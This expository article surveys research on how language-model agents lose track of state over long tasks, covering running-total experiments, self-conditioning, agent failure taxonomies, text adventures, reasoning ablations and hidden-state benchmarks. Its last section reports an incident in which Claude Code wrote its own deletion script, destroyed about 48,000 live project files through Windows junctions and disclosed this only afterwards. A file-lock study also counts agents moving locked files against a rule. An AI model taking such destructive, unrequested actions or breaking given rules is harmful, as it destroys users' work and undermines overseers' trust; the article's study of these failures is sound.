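
The main experiment used one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, over 100 runs each. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, which the formula converts to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. With a steady accuracy of 99%, a model would take 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

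Larger models kept the total correct for clearly more turns. The gains showed no sign of shrinking, but each family had at most four sizes, too few to establish a law. The larger models' advantage can't have come from knowing more facts, because the dictionary was in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may contain redundant circuits that cancel each other's mistakes. They tried to imitate this by sampling several answers from Gemma 3 12B and taking the most common one, but this helped only slightly.

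Separate tests of each part of the task showed which part was difficult. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a word's value and at adding two numbers throughout the test. Their accuracy slowly declined when they were given each number and only had to add it to their own previous total, and it fell further when they also had to look the number up. The difficulty therefore lies in carrying a state forward while doing something else, which agents also have to do. Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors, at a rate of around 0.1 for most models, so not every error was a lost total.

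### Past errors that make new ones likelier

The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, but in these runs it fell from turn to turn, even though an old mistake didn't automatically make every later turn wrong. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly.

Accuracy might fall over many turns because the text gets longer, or because the model imitates its own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what fraction of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length explains some of the drop. Accuracy dropped further when they put more errors in a history of the same length.

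When the history was correct, larger models did better at turn 100, and the largest ones tested without reasoning (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. But even their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in a text, which helps them learn from worked examples but also makes them more likely to continue a string of mistakes.

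The planted histories show that past errors can cause new ones, but the highest error rates are rather artificial, because a person who saw a hundred wrong totals in a row might also doubt that the task was to add.

Self-conditioning also can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted only 15 turns. Until a model makes its first mistake, its history contains no mistakes to imitate, so the effect can't shorten an error-free run. After one small mistake, the model becomes more likely to make others. This matters a lot for an agent that could still have recovered, but hardly at all for the running total, where one mistake already counts as failure.

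Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in annotated failures of real agents by searching for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. This is much weaker evidence than the planted errors, because an agent may repeat a mistake when it still has the same wrong idea, regardless of what its history contains.

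### What trained reasoning changed

A *reasoning model* is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever fraction of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have this effect. Gemma 3 models still did worse after a history of errors, even when the planted answers came with matching reasoning. The software deleted the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning after each turn but kept Gemma's in the history, because Gemma stopped reasoning without it. Either this deletion or reinforcement learning could have protected the Qwen3 models.

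Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than about six values at once with 80% accuracy. The table shows the longest lists that several reasoning models from 2025 could handle with the same accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy per word that this would require, according to the formula.

| Model | Words in one turn | Implied accuracy per word |
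|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The last column isn't a true error rate, because a model may correct mistakes in its reasoning before answering. The researchers also tried a version in which the model multiplies small matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Even the largest models couldn't multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but they did much better with it.

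### Why agents fail on longer tasks

Real tasks also require a plan, and the environment can respond in unexpected ways. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could do and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They collected 3,132 attempts at using websites, running operating-system commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated pair of robot arms. The agents failed in 1,995 of these attempts.

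The text names the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but a figure caption attributes the same failure counts to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is safer to call the models "the GPT model" and "the Claude model".

Success on the robot tasks fell much faster than compounding alone would predict. The GPT model succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three lengths. The Claude model went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. For independent errors to explain the first drop, the second-shortest tasks would have to be about 12 times as long as the shortest for the GPT model, and about 36 times for the Claude model.

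A likelier explanation is that the longer tasks required something the short ones didn't. In one failed plan, the robot picks up a cube, moves to a second cube and tries to grasp it while still holding the first. An agent that only has to pick up one cube can't make this mistake. The model also had no chance to notice the problem, because in these tasks it wrote the whole plan before the robot moved.

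To find out why the agents failed, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven categories:

- environment: something disrupted the task, or the agent didn't detect that the environment had changed or had failed to change
- instruction: the request was unclear, or the agent missed part of it
- false assumption: the agent relied on a general belief without checking it
- planning error: the agent chose wrong steps or put them in the wrong order
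- catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignored an earlier constraint that was still in the text
- history error accumulation: an early mistake distorted later steps
- memory limitation: the agent no longer had information it needed

Planning errors were the most common type, at 65% of the GPT model's failures and 47% of the Claude model's. They made up 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases and 75% on websites, but only 37% with operating-system commands. Of the failures with those commands, 26% concerned instructions, 17% the environment and 15% memory.

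The environment category most closely matches losing track of the state. It accounted for 33% of the Claude model's failures overall and 44% of its failures with operating-system commands. For example, an agent might miss a "permission denied" error and keep issuing commands as if the first had worked. But the category also includes disturbances such as a slow network, and the published percentages don't separate these from cases where the agent missed a change.

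Some errors in other categories also involve wrong beliefs about the environment. In one attempt, an agent saved a list of files to `file_list.txt`. The command printed nothing because its output went to the file, but the agent concluded that there were no files and answered 0. Like the Gemini agent, it misread an observation that was consistent with more than one state.

History error accumulation accounted for only 0.1% of failures with operating-system commands and none elsewhere. These low figures probably reflect the labelling rather than an absence of errors building up. In their printed examples, the researchers categorised each failure by its immediate cause at the point where the attempt went wrong. If the judge did the same, it would classify a bad plan that led to ten further mistakes as a planning error.

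The boundaries between the categories are also uncertain. Two experts labelled 40 failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with one expert was higher, at 0.84, but that check also covered only 40 attempts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, partly because the gap between the two models narrowed as tasks got longer. This is weak evidence, since the simple formula also predicts a narrowing gap. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 50% of 69-step tasks, while one with 98% completes 25%. At 400 steps, the figures are 2% and nearly 0%, although the better model can still handle tasks twice as long at any given success rate. The study also didn't compare models of different sizes within the same family, which would be a more direct test.

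### Lost items and forgotten paths in text adventures

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, each of which can take a person more than 30 hours. The model had up to 500 moves and could see its entire history, which sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens. It wrote a brief reason before each move and had no notepad or map.

As the history grew, models often treated an item as picked up when it wasn't. In *Zork I*, they misremembered leaving a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken, which were still in the history. Models also became more likely to repeat old moves as the history grew. This resembles self-conditioning, but nobody tested for that by changing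 the history.

Phan and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often they happened. The scores are the average percentage of each game's essential checkpoints that the models reached. In one version, the models also received the official hint booklets.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
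| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4% | 31.8% | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 18.9% | 41.9% | 2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 |

No model finished a game without hints. The hints roughly doubled the progress of most of these models, so a large part of the difficulty was solving the puzzles rather than remembering where things were. Giving GPT-5 another 300 moves without hints raised its score only from 37.8% to 41.2%. Either losing track of the game or being unable to solve the next puzzle could explain such a small gain.

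The smaller versions usually did worse, except for Grok 3 mini without hints. These comparisons isolate the effect of size less well than those with the running total, because a company's small and large models can also differ in training. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the frontier models of late 2026 can do.

### Making fewer errors and noticing them

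The running-total experiment is good evidence that larger models have a lower $e$ in the repair formula, meaning that they make fewer mistakes per step and so complete longer tasks. Size helps more with some mistakes than with others, as the uneven gains from 13 to 70 billion parameters on the "removed" tag problems showed.

The running-total experiment provides much less information about $r$, the chance of noticing an error and correcting it. A run counted as a failure after one mistake, even if the model recovered on the next turn. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did well after a history of wrong answers, but Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model that ignores its old answers can avoid being misled by the errors in them without noticing those errors.

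Models were also prompted to check their previous total at each turn and recalculate it if needed. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but they ran out of context sooner and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the history worked better, because fewer of the model's past mistakes remained in its input. This suits a running total, which requires only the latest number, but an agent that discarded its early history might lose track of which files it had moved.

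Results from TextQuests hint that stronger models recover better. The game saved itself after every move, and the model could return to any earlier point. After 500 moves, this feature had raised progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 6 points for Grok 3 mini. However, TextQuests also describes models using it to try out different solutions, which doesn't require noticing a false belief. Some mistakes are also hard to miss, because a text adventure displays a message when the player dies. Going back even makes the state harder to track, because the history still describes the undone moves.

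To measure $r$ directly, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same false belief, show them an observation that contradicts it, and count how often each model revises the belief.

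## What reasoning before each action changes

Written reasoning could help an agent work out the current state just before it acts. If the software keeps the text, it could also give the agent notes to read at later steps. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested these two effects separately in a small simulated file system.

### Locks that change during the task

The file system contains three log files (`alpha.log`, `beta.log` and `gamma.log`) and `report.txt`. Each file is in `/logs` or `/archive` and is either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end. It has eight turns and can run one command per turn, including `stat`, which reports whether a file is locked.

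The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent sees which file the job changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The changes are therefore not silent, and the text always contains enough information to work out which files are locked. For example, a file that started locked is unlocked after one flip and locked again after two.

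The table shows a real episode in which Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning. The last three columns give the actual state of the locks after each turn. `report.txt` stayed locked throughout.

| Turn | Command | Observation | alpha | beta | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | the list of locks | unlocked | locked | locked |
| 1 | `cd /logs` | now in `/logs` | unlocked | locked | locked |
| 2 | `ls` | beta and gamma are here; a job flipped gamma | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
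| 3 | `stat gamma.log` | unlocked | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 4 | `mv gamma.log` | moved; a job flipped beta | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 5 | `stat beta.log` | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| 6 | `mv beta.log` | moved; a job flipped beta | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 7 | `stat beta.log` | locked | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| 8 | `done` | | unlocked | locked | unlocked |

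The agent succeeded, since `alpha.log` was in the archive from the start, but it used three turns on checks it didn't need. It could have worked out the results of the first two from the opening list and a single flip, and the third was on a file it had already archived. An agent that relied only on the opening list would have left both files in `/logs`. If the files had started unlocked, it would have tried to move them while they were locked.

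### Writing reasoning and keeping it

A locked file doesn't move, but the attempt still breaks the rule. The main measure is the *violation rate*:

$$V = \frac{\text{attempts to move or delete a locked file in /logs}}{\text{attempts to move or delete any file in /logs}}$$

Mouseli and Moayedi used Qwen3-8B and a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Both can reason or answer directly with the same weights. When a model reasoned, the software kept either all of its earlier text, only the short replies that followed the reasoning, or only the commands. The earlier commands and observations stayed in the history in every case. This gives two effects, one for writing reasoning and one for keeping it:

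$$\Delta_{\text{write}} = V(\text{no reasoning}) - V(\text{reasoning, later deleted})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{keep}} = V(\text{reasoning, later deleted}) - V(\text{reasoning, kept})$$

In both formulas, "deleted" means that only the commands remain. The table gives violation rates in per cent, including those for a longer version with sixteen turns and seven flips.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
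|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Reasoning; only commands kept | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Reasoning; commands and replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning; everything kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

In the eight-turn episodes, writing reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping it lowered the rate by another 0.5, too little to distinguish from chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reductions were 10.4 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of tasks with reasoning and 44% without it, so the agents didn't avoid violations by doing nothing.

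Keeping the reasoning mattered more in the longer episodes. It reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7% and raised the completion rate from 67% to 75%. The study tested only these two lengths, so it gives little idea of what would happen over hundreds of turns.

Reasoning also reduced violations in Qwen3 models of other sizes, by 26 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 16 at 1.7 billion, 20 at 4 billion and 12 at 14 billion. The smallest model attempted few moves, so its figure is imprecise, and reasoning didn't help it complete more tasks. The gain at 14 billion was smaller partly because that model performed better without reasoning. The gain might shrink further in much larger models, but the study included none.

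### When a note goes out of date

An agent's earlier notes do help when it acts without reasoning first. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions from each model and had it choose a command without reasoning. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 5.3% of these decisions when its notes were deleted and 1.3% when they were kept. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 9.8% and 1.3%. Part of the reduction came from making fewer moves. Qwen3.5-9B correctly moved 24 files when it had its notes but didn't reason, compared with 67 when it reasoned without notes.

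A note records what was true when the agent wrote it. Suppose the agent correctly wrote "`beta.log` is unlocked", and a background job then locked the file. To test whether the agent would still act on the note, the researchers found 75 such moments for each model and prepared two versions of each, identical except that one ended with an announcement that a job had flipped the file's lock. The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent moved the file.

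| Condition | Qwen3-8B: note still correct | Qwen3-8B: note now wrong | Qwen3.5-9B: note still correct | Qwen3.5-9B: note now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes deleted | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasoning, notes deleted | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B acted on the outdated note 31 times, only five fewer than when the note was correct. Deleting the notes cut this to 10 but didn't make the agent more responsive to the announcement, since it moved the file just as often when that was allowed. Qwen3.5-9B acted on the outdated note 17 times without reasoning. With reasoning, it did so once and checked the lock first in 36 cases.

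In another 75 cases per model, the note listed a file as locked, and a job then unlocked it. An agent that ignores the announcement of the unlocking misses a chance to finish the task but breaks no rule. With its notes, Qwen3-8B moved the newly unlocked file 9 times without reasoning and 19 times with it.

Reasoning therefore made both agents respond to the change, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in more than a quarter of cases. In all 21 of these cases, a job had flipped the same file's lock earlier in the episode. The agent's reasoning either failed to distinguish the two announcements or noted that the lock had been flipped "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked.

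The researchers then labelled each announcement with its position, for example "Event after command 4", and told the model that each line was a separate event. In a fresh run, the labels halved Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 when it reasoned before each action, but made no clear difference when it didn't. This is good evidence that the model had confused the two events, and it suggests a simple improvement to the software around an agent. However, the researchers had added the final announcement themselves in all 21 of the original errors, so agents might make this mistake less often in ordinary episodes.

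### What the reasoning has to say

Extra text gives a model more computation even if it means nothing. To test whether the content mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved moments per model and changed only what came just before the command. The table shows the share of attempted moves that were illegal. These rates aren't comparable with those for whole episodes, because the moments were selected from the third turn onwards.

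| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of all locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

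Dots used as filler didn't help, which matches the result in small transformers that compose permutations. Reasoning from another episode didn't help either; it was fluent and on topic, but it described the wrong locks.

The most surprising result came from the accurate table, which lowered the share of moves that were illegal but raised Qwen3-8B's total number of illegal moves from 21 to 32. Given the table, the model almost stopped checking locks (18 checks instead of 155) and issued nearly twice as many `mv` commands. It often moved files that the table listed as locked.

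In another test, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and had each model reason about both. They then swapped the reasoning. When the reasoning matched the history, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When the reasoning came from the other history, it moved the file 43 times, although the history showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs. When the reasoning was held constant, there were at most two pairs in which changing the history affected whether the agent moved the file.

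The same happened with Qwen3-8B when a job had flipped the lock once. Without reasoning, the agent followed the outdated opening value, moving the file 17 times in 122 pairs when it was locked and only 4 times when it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file 4 times and the unlocked file 37 times. With swapped reasoning, it moved the locked file 39 times. Reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B in a more limited way, making it more cautious here but no better at spotting files it could move. Its moves of the locked file fell from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs, but it still moved the unlocked file only 12 times.

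The agents seem to follow the plan in their reasoning more than the facts listed there. When the researchers changed only the explicit statements about a lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. One edited version of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning contained "`alpha.log`: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

### Knowing about a lock and ignoring it

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether an agent that moves a locked file believes the file is unlocked. They asked the agent whether each file was locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a random unlocked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

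Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 on files whose last written value was still correct and 0.28 on files whose written value was out of date. The lower score is worse than guessing because the model tended to repeat the old value. Reasoning raised the score on outdated files to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated files with or without reasoning.

Outdated values explain very few of the actual violations, though. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 illegal moves of log files involved a file whose last written value was "locked" and had not changed since. The model answers almost perfectly when asked about the state of such files, yet it tried to move them anyway.

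In the main result, most of the fall from 22.8% to about 2% comes from reasoning that helps the agent obey a rule about facts it can already read. The evidence that reasoning helps the agent track state comes from the smaller tests in which a job flips a lock after the agent last received information about that lock.

A model can answer a question correctly and still take the wrong action because it computes the two differently. The researchers copied activations from a history in which a file was locked into one in which it was unlocked. In Qwen3-8B, copying the activations from the part of the history after the opening statement about the lock reproduced up to 57% of the difference in the probability of the `mv` command, but at most 19% of the difference in the answer. The answer depended mainly on activations at the words of the question. As in the boxes task, the question seems to prompt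 the model to collect the relevant facts, and written reasoning before a command could do the same.

Reasoning may therefore help by connecting "this file is locked" to "so I must not move it". The old notes give some support for this. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made 24 illegal moves in 400 decisions when the notes were reduced to plain statements about locks, and 8 when they contained only the sentences that combined a lock with an action.

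The study is limited to an environment with four files, two models from one developer, and a history that was always fully visible. An agent whose software shortens or summarises its history might depend much more on old reasoning. The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of computation, since an agent without reasoning had to answer in at most 12 tokens.

### Whether other models need their old reasoning

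The benefit of keeping earlier reasoning may be small only for Qwen models. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning from earlier turns in a multi-turn tool-use test, but let the models reason in the current turn. The scores of all three Qwen3 models changed by about three points or less. But Baichuan-M2-32B went from completing 51.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and GLM-Z1-9B from 19.2% to 2.7%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-32B is as large as Baichuan-M2-32B and lost nothing.

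An agent's success rate can stay steady even when the agent does more work. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 tool calls when it had its earlier reasoning and 410 when it didn't, because it had to work out the same plan again.

Qwen3 models may have learned to manage without old reasoning because the software that formats their conversations deletes it by default. That could explain why deletion sometimes has little effect on them. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference for Qwen3 models in ScienceWorld, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, deletion lowered four models' scores by 9 to 23 percentage points. The task may matter because an agent doing research has to carry findings forward, while one playing a game can often look at the room again. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) likewise reports that keeping reasoning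 helped most in deep search and software engineering.

An agent's earlier reasoning can also hurt its performance. In the ScienceWorld experiments by Wisznia and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 3 of 88 tasks when given its earlier reasoning and 20 without it. The researchers returned that reasoning in a custom format, which may have contributed to the lower score.

### Counting records and checking palindromes

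In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records in a long passage, each giving a city and its score, and asked models to count them. Without reasoning, median accuracy across 12 models or pairs of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty, even in passages of only 1,000 tokens. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the counts and passages of up to 20,000 tokens.

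Without reasoning, the models spread their attention over all the records at once. When they reasoned first, they listed the records one at a time and looked up the next one at each step. To see where the final answer came from, the researchers erased the activations for either the original records or the written list. Erasing the records made no difference, but erasing the list reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 97% to 1%. Swapping the reasoning in the file system gave a similar result, with the agent's command depending much more on the written reasoning than on the original history.

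The gain can shrink as the passage grows. With five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, from 37% to 100%. In 20,000 tokens, it raised accuracy only from 33% to 43%. Reasoning divides the count into simple steps, but the model must still find the right place in the text at each step. This is harder in a longer text, and the errors compound as they do in other long tasks. An agent with a long history must search in a similar way whenever it reasons about a file it last used hours ago.

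Reasoning can also make a model worse. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether strings were palindromes, given zero, one or four worked examples. The table gives Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy in per cent.

| Examples shown | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

Reasoning helped until the researchers added examples. With four examples, reasoning made the model reject many more real palindromes. The examples may have shown the answer directly after the question, which could have discouraged careful reasoning, but nobody tested this. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on four of the benchmark's easier tasks, where the model was already close to perfect.

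Checking a palindrome requires no memory of earlier changes, so this result is weak evidence about state tracking, but it does show that turning reasoning on doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues also caution that turning it on changes other things, such as the conversation format and output length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

### Switching reasoning on and training a model to reason

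In most of these experiments, researchers turned reasoning on and off in a model that had already learned to reason, so the comparison measures the effect of the written reasoning but not of the training. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in the history affected Gemma 3 models prompted to reason but not the Qwen3 reasoning models, which hints that training matters.

The counting study is a cleaner example, in which Shan and colleagues trained two very small, four-layer transformers to count letters in a jumbled text. The model that learned to list the letters before giving the total reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the model that learned to give the total directly. The first model learned by imitating correct lists, so useful step-by-step tracking doesn't always require reinforcement learning.

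For agents, the evidence on reinforcement learning is more suggestive than conclusive. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) first taught agents to describe the state and predict the next one, then trained them by reinforcement learning. Their prediction accuracy rose from 31.9% to 46.6% during reinforcement learning. When the researchers hid the state descriptions and predictions from the first stage, the agents did worse after reinforcement learning.

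Two later studies compared models' reasoning before and after such training. In *StateTree* (2026), a model trained on long dialogues began using the latest information about a person instead of mixing it with older statements. In *$R^3$* (2026), reinforcement learning led a robot-control model to assess the current state before choosing its next step. Both findings come from reading examples of the reasoning, so they don't show how much more accurate the models' beliefs became.

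Mouseli and Moayedi also ran their file task on the *base* version of Qwen3-8B, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant or reason at length. Both versions used the same plain-text format here. The table shows violation rates in per cent.

| Condition | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 32.6 | 27.1 |
| Reasoning; only commands kept | 32.4 | 17.7 |
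| Reasoning; everything kept | 18.9 | 7.6 |

When the history included earlier reasoning, both models kept reasoning before they acted, and the rate fell by 14 points for the base model and 20 for the fully trained one. Even the base model could therefore benefit from reasoning. The middle row, where reasoning appears useless to the base model, is a poor test of this because both models wrote almost no reasoning on more than 80% of turns in that condition. They apparently imitated a history that contained only commands. The larger gain after full training can't be credited to reasoning practice alone, because that training also taught the model to follow instructions.

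## Changes the agent is not shown

In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, a message reported every change to a lock. Most real environments report far fewer changes, so an agent can be wrong about their state even if its reasoning is sound. The table gives invented examples of four ways this can happen.

| What happens | Example | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A command changes the state and prints nothing | `chmod a-w notes.txt` makes a file read-only without any output | Infer it from the command |
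| A tool returns a wrong result without an error | A request for all unpaid orders returns only the first 100 of 150 | Compare the result with other evidence |
| Another person or process changes something | A colleague renames `notes.txt` after the agent has read it | Look at the folder again |
| The interface hides a fact | A phone's screen doesn't show what is on the clipboard | Recall what it last copied, or paste it somewhere harmless |

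When a file is renamed and nothing in the agent's history records the change, the agent has to check the file system again to find out. Using its history better would help only if it had forgotten something recorded there, such as the effect of its own `chmod`.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) contains a measure that makes this distinction precise. Suppose an agent is about to take action $a_t$ and wants to predict the next observation. Write $U$ for its average uncertainty in bits (the *entropy*), where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If the agent knows only the current observation $o_t$, its uncertainty has two parts:

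$$U(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) = I(h_t; o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) + U(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The term $I$ is the part that an agent would remove by using its whole history $h_t$ perfectly, and the last term is the part that would remain.

An agent about to paste from a phone's clipboard has one bit of uncertainty if the clipboard holds one of two equally likely addresses. The agent's history removes the whole bit if the agent copied the address itself ten steps ago, but none of it if another app put the address there. The last term also includes uncertainty from pure chance, such as whether a network request will time out, which the agent cannot remove by observing more.

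### Identical screens with different outcomes

*The GUI Is Not the State* presents a benchmark of 800 *strict pairs* from real Android apps. In each pair, two sessions reach identical screens and then continue with the same action, but a hidden difference leads to different results. For example, the sessions might have copied different text before opening the same empty note. The benchmark has 200 pairs for each of four kinds of hidden fact: whether or where a saved item exists, what is on the clipboard, the order of a collection of items, and the state of a timer.

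Code2World and gWorld, two world models with 8 billion parameters, normally predict the next screen from only the current screen and the action. With this input, both scored 0% on a test that counts a pair as correct only if both predictions are right. This score is expected, because the two cases in a pair have different correct answers but give the model the same input, and a model tends to make the same prediction from the same input.

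The researchers then gave the models more information. In one condition, the models received the full history. In another, a separate 2-billion-parameter model read the history and extracted the hidden fact for them. In the last, the researchers gave them the true fact. The table shows the percentage of pairs the models got right.

| Hidden fact | History: Code2World | History: gWorld | Extracted fact: Code2World | Extracted fact: gWorld | True fact: Code2World | True fact: gWorld |
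|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved item | 2 | 14 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 93 |
| Clipboard | 51 | 46 | 85 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Order | 0 | 1.5 | 71.5 | 68 | 84 | 84.5 |
| Timer | 0 | 0 | 81 | 86.5 | 95 | 100 |

This benchmark tests whether a model can infer a hidden fact from the history, rather than whether it looks for that fact. The small model recovered the fact exactly in 89% of sessions, so the history usually contained enough information, and the world models mostly failed to use it. Both world models were built to work from single screens, so their failure may reflect that design more than a weakness of agents in general. On the saved-item problems, adding the history lowered Code2World's accuracy on individual predictions from 29% to 12%.

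The high scores in the other columns also depended on a lot of help. The small model was told what kind of fact to look for, whereas an agent has to realise for itself that the clipboard matters. The software then worked out what the fact implied for the next action before passing it on, so the world models mainly had to draw the right screen.

Two agents did only slightly better with the improved predictions on AndroidWorld, a general set of phone tasks. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 58.6% with the ordinary world model to 60.3%, a gain of two tasks, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 44.8% to 47.4%, a gain of three. AndroidWorld may have few tasks that depend on a hidden fact, so this is a weak test of how much such facts matter.

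### The Windows junction incident

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The fullest account is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), in Russian. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

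The old copy contained 614 *junctions*, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to other folders. If `mirror\data` is a junction to `project\data`, deleting `mirror\data\prices.csv` also deletes `project\data\prices.csv`, because they are the same file.

According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted what they linked to. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributes 7,332 of these to the old mirror and the rest, about 87%, to the live project. The script also damaged the `.git` folder, which stores the project's earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The agent told the developer that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

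The script's actions suggest that the agent took everything it could reach through the mirror's folder to be part of an outdated copy. The rest of the story depends on the developer's word, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on the Reddit post, which has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* presents the mechanism as fact but takes its information from TechRadar, so the three articles can't be counted as separate confirmations.

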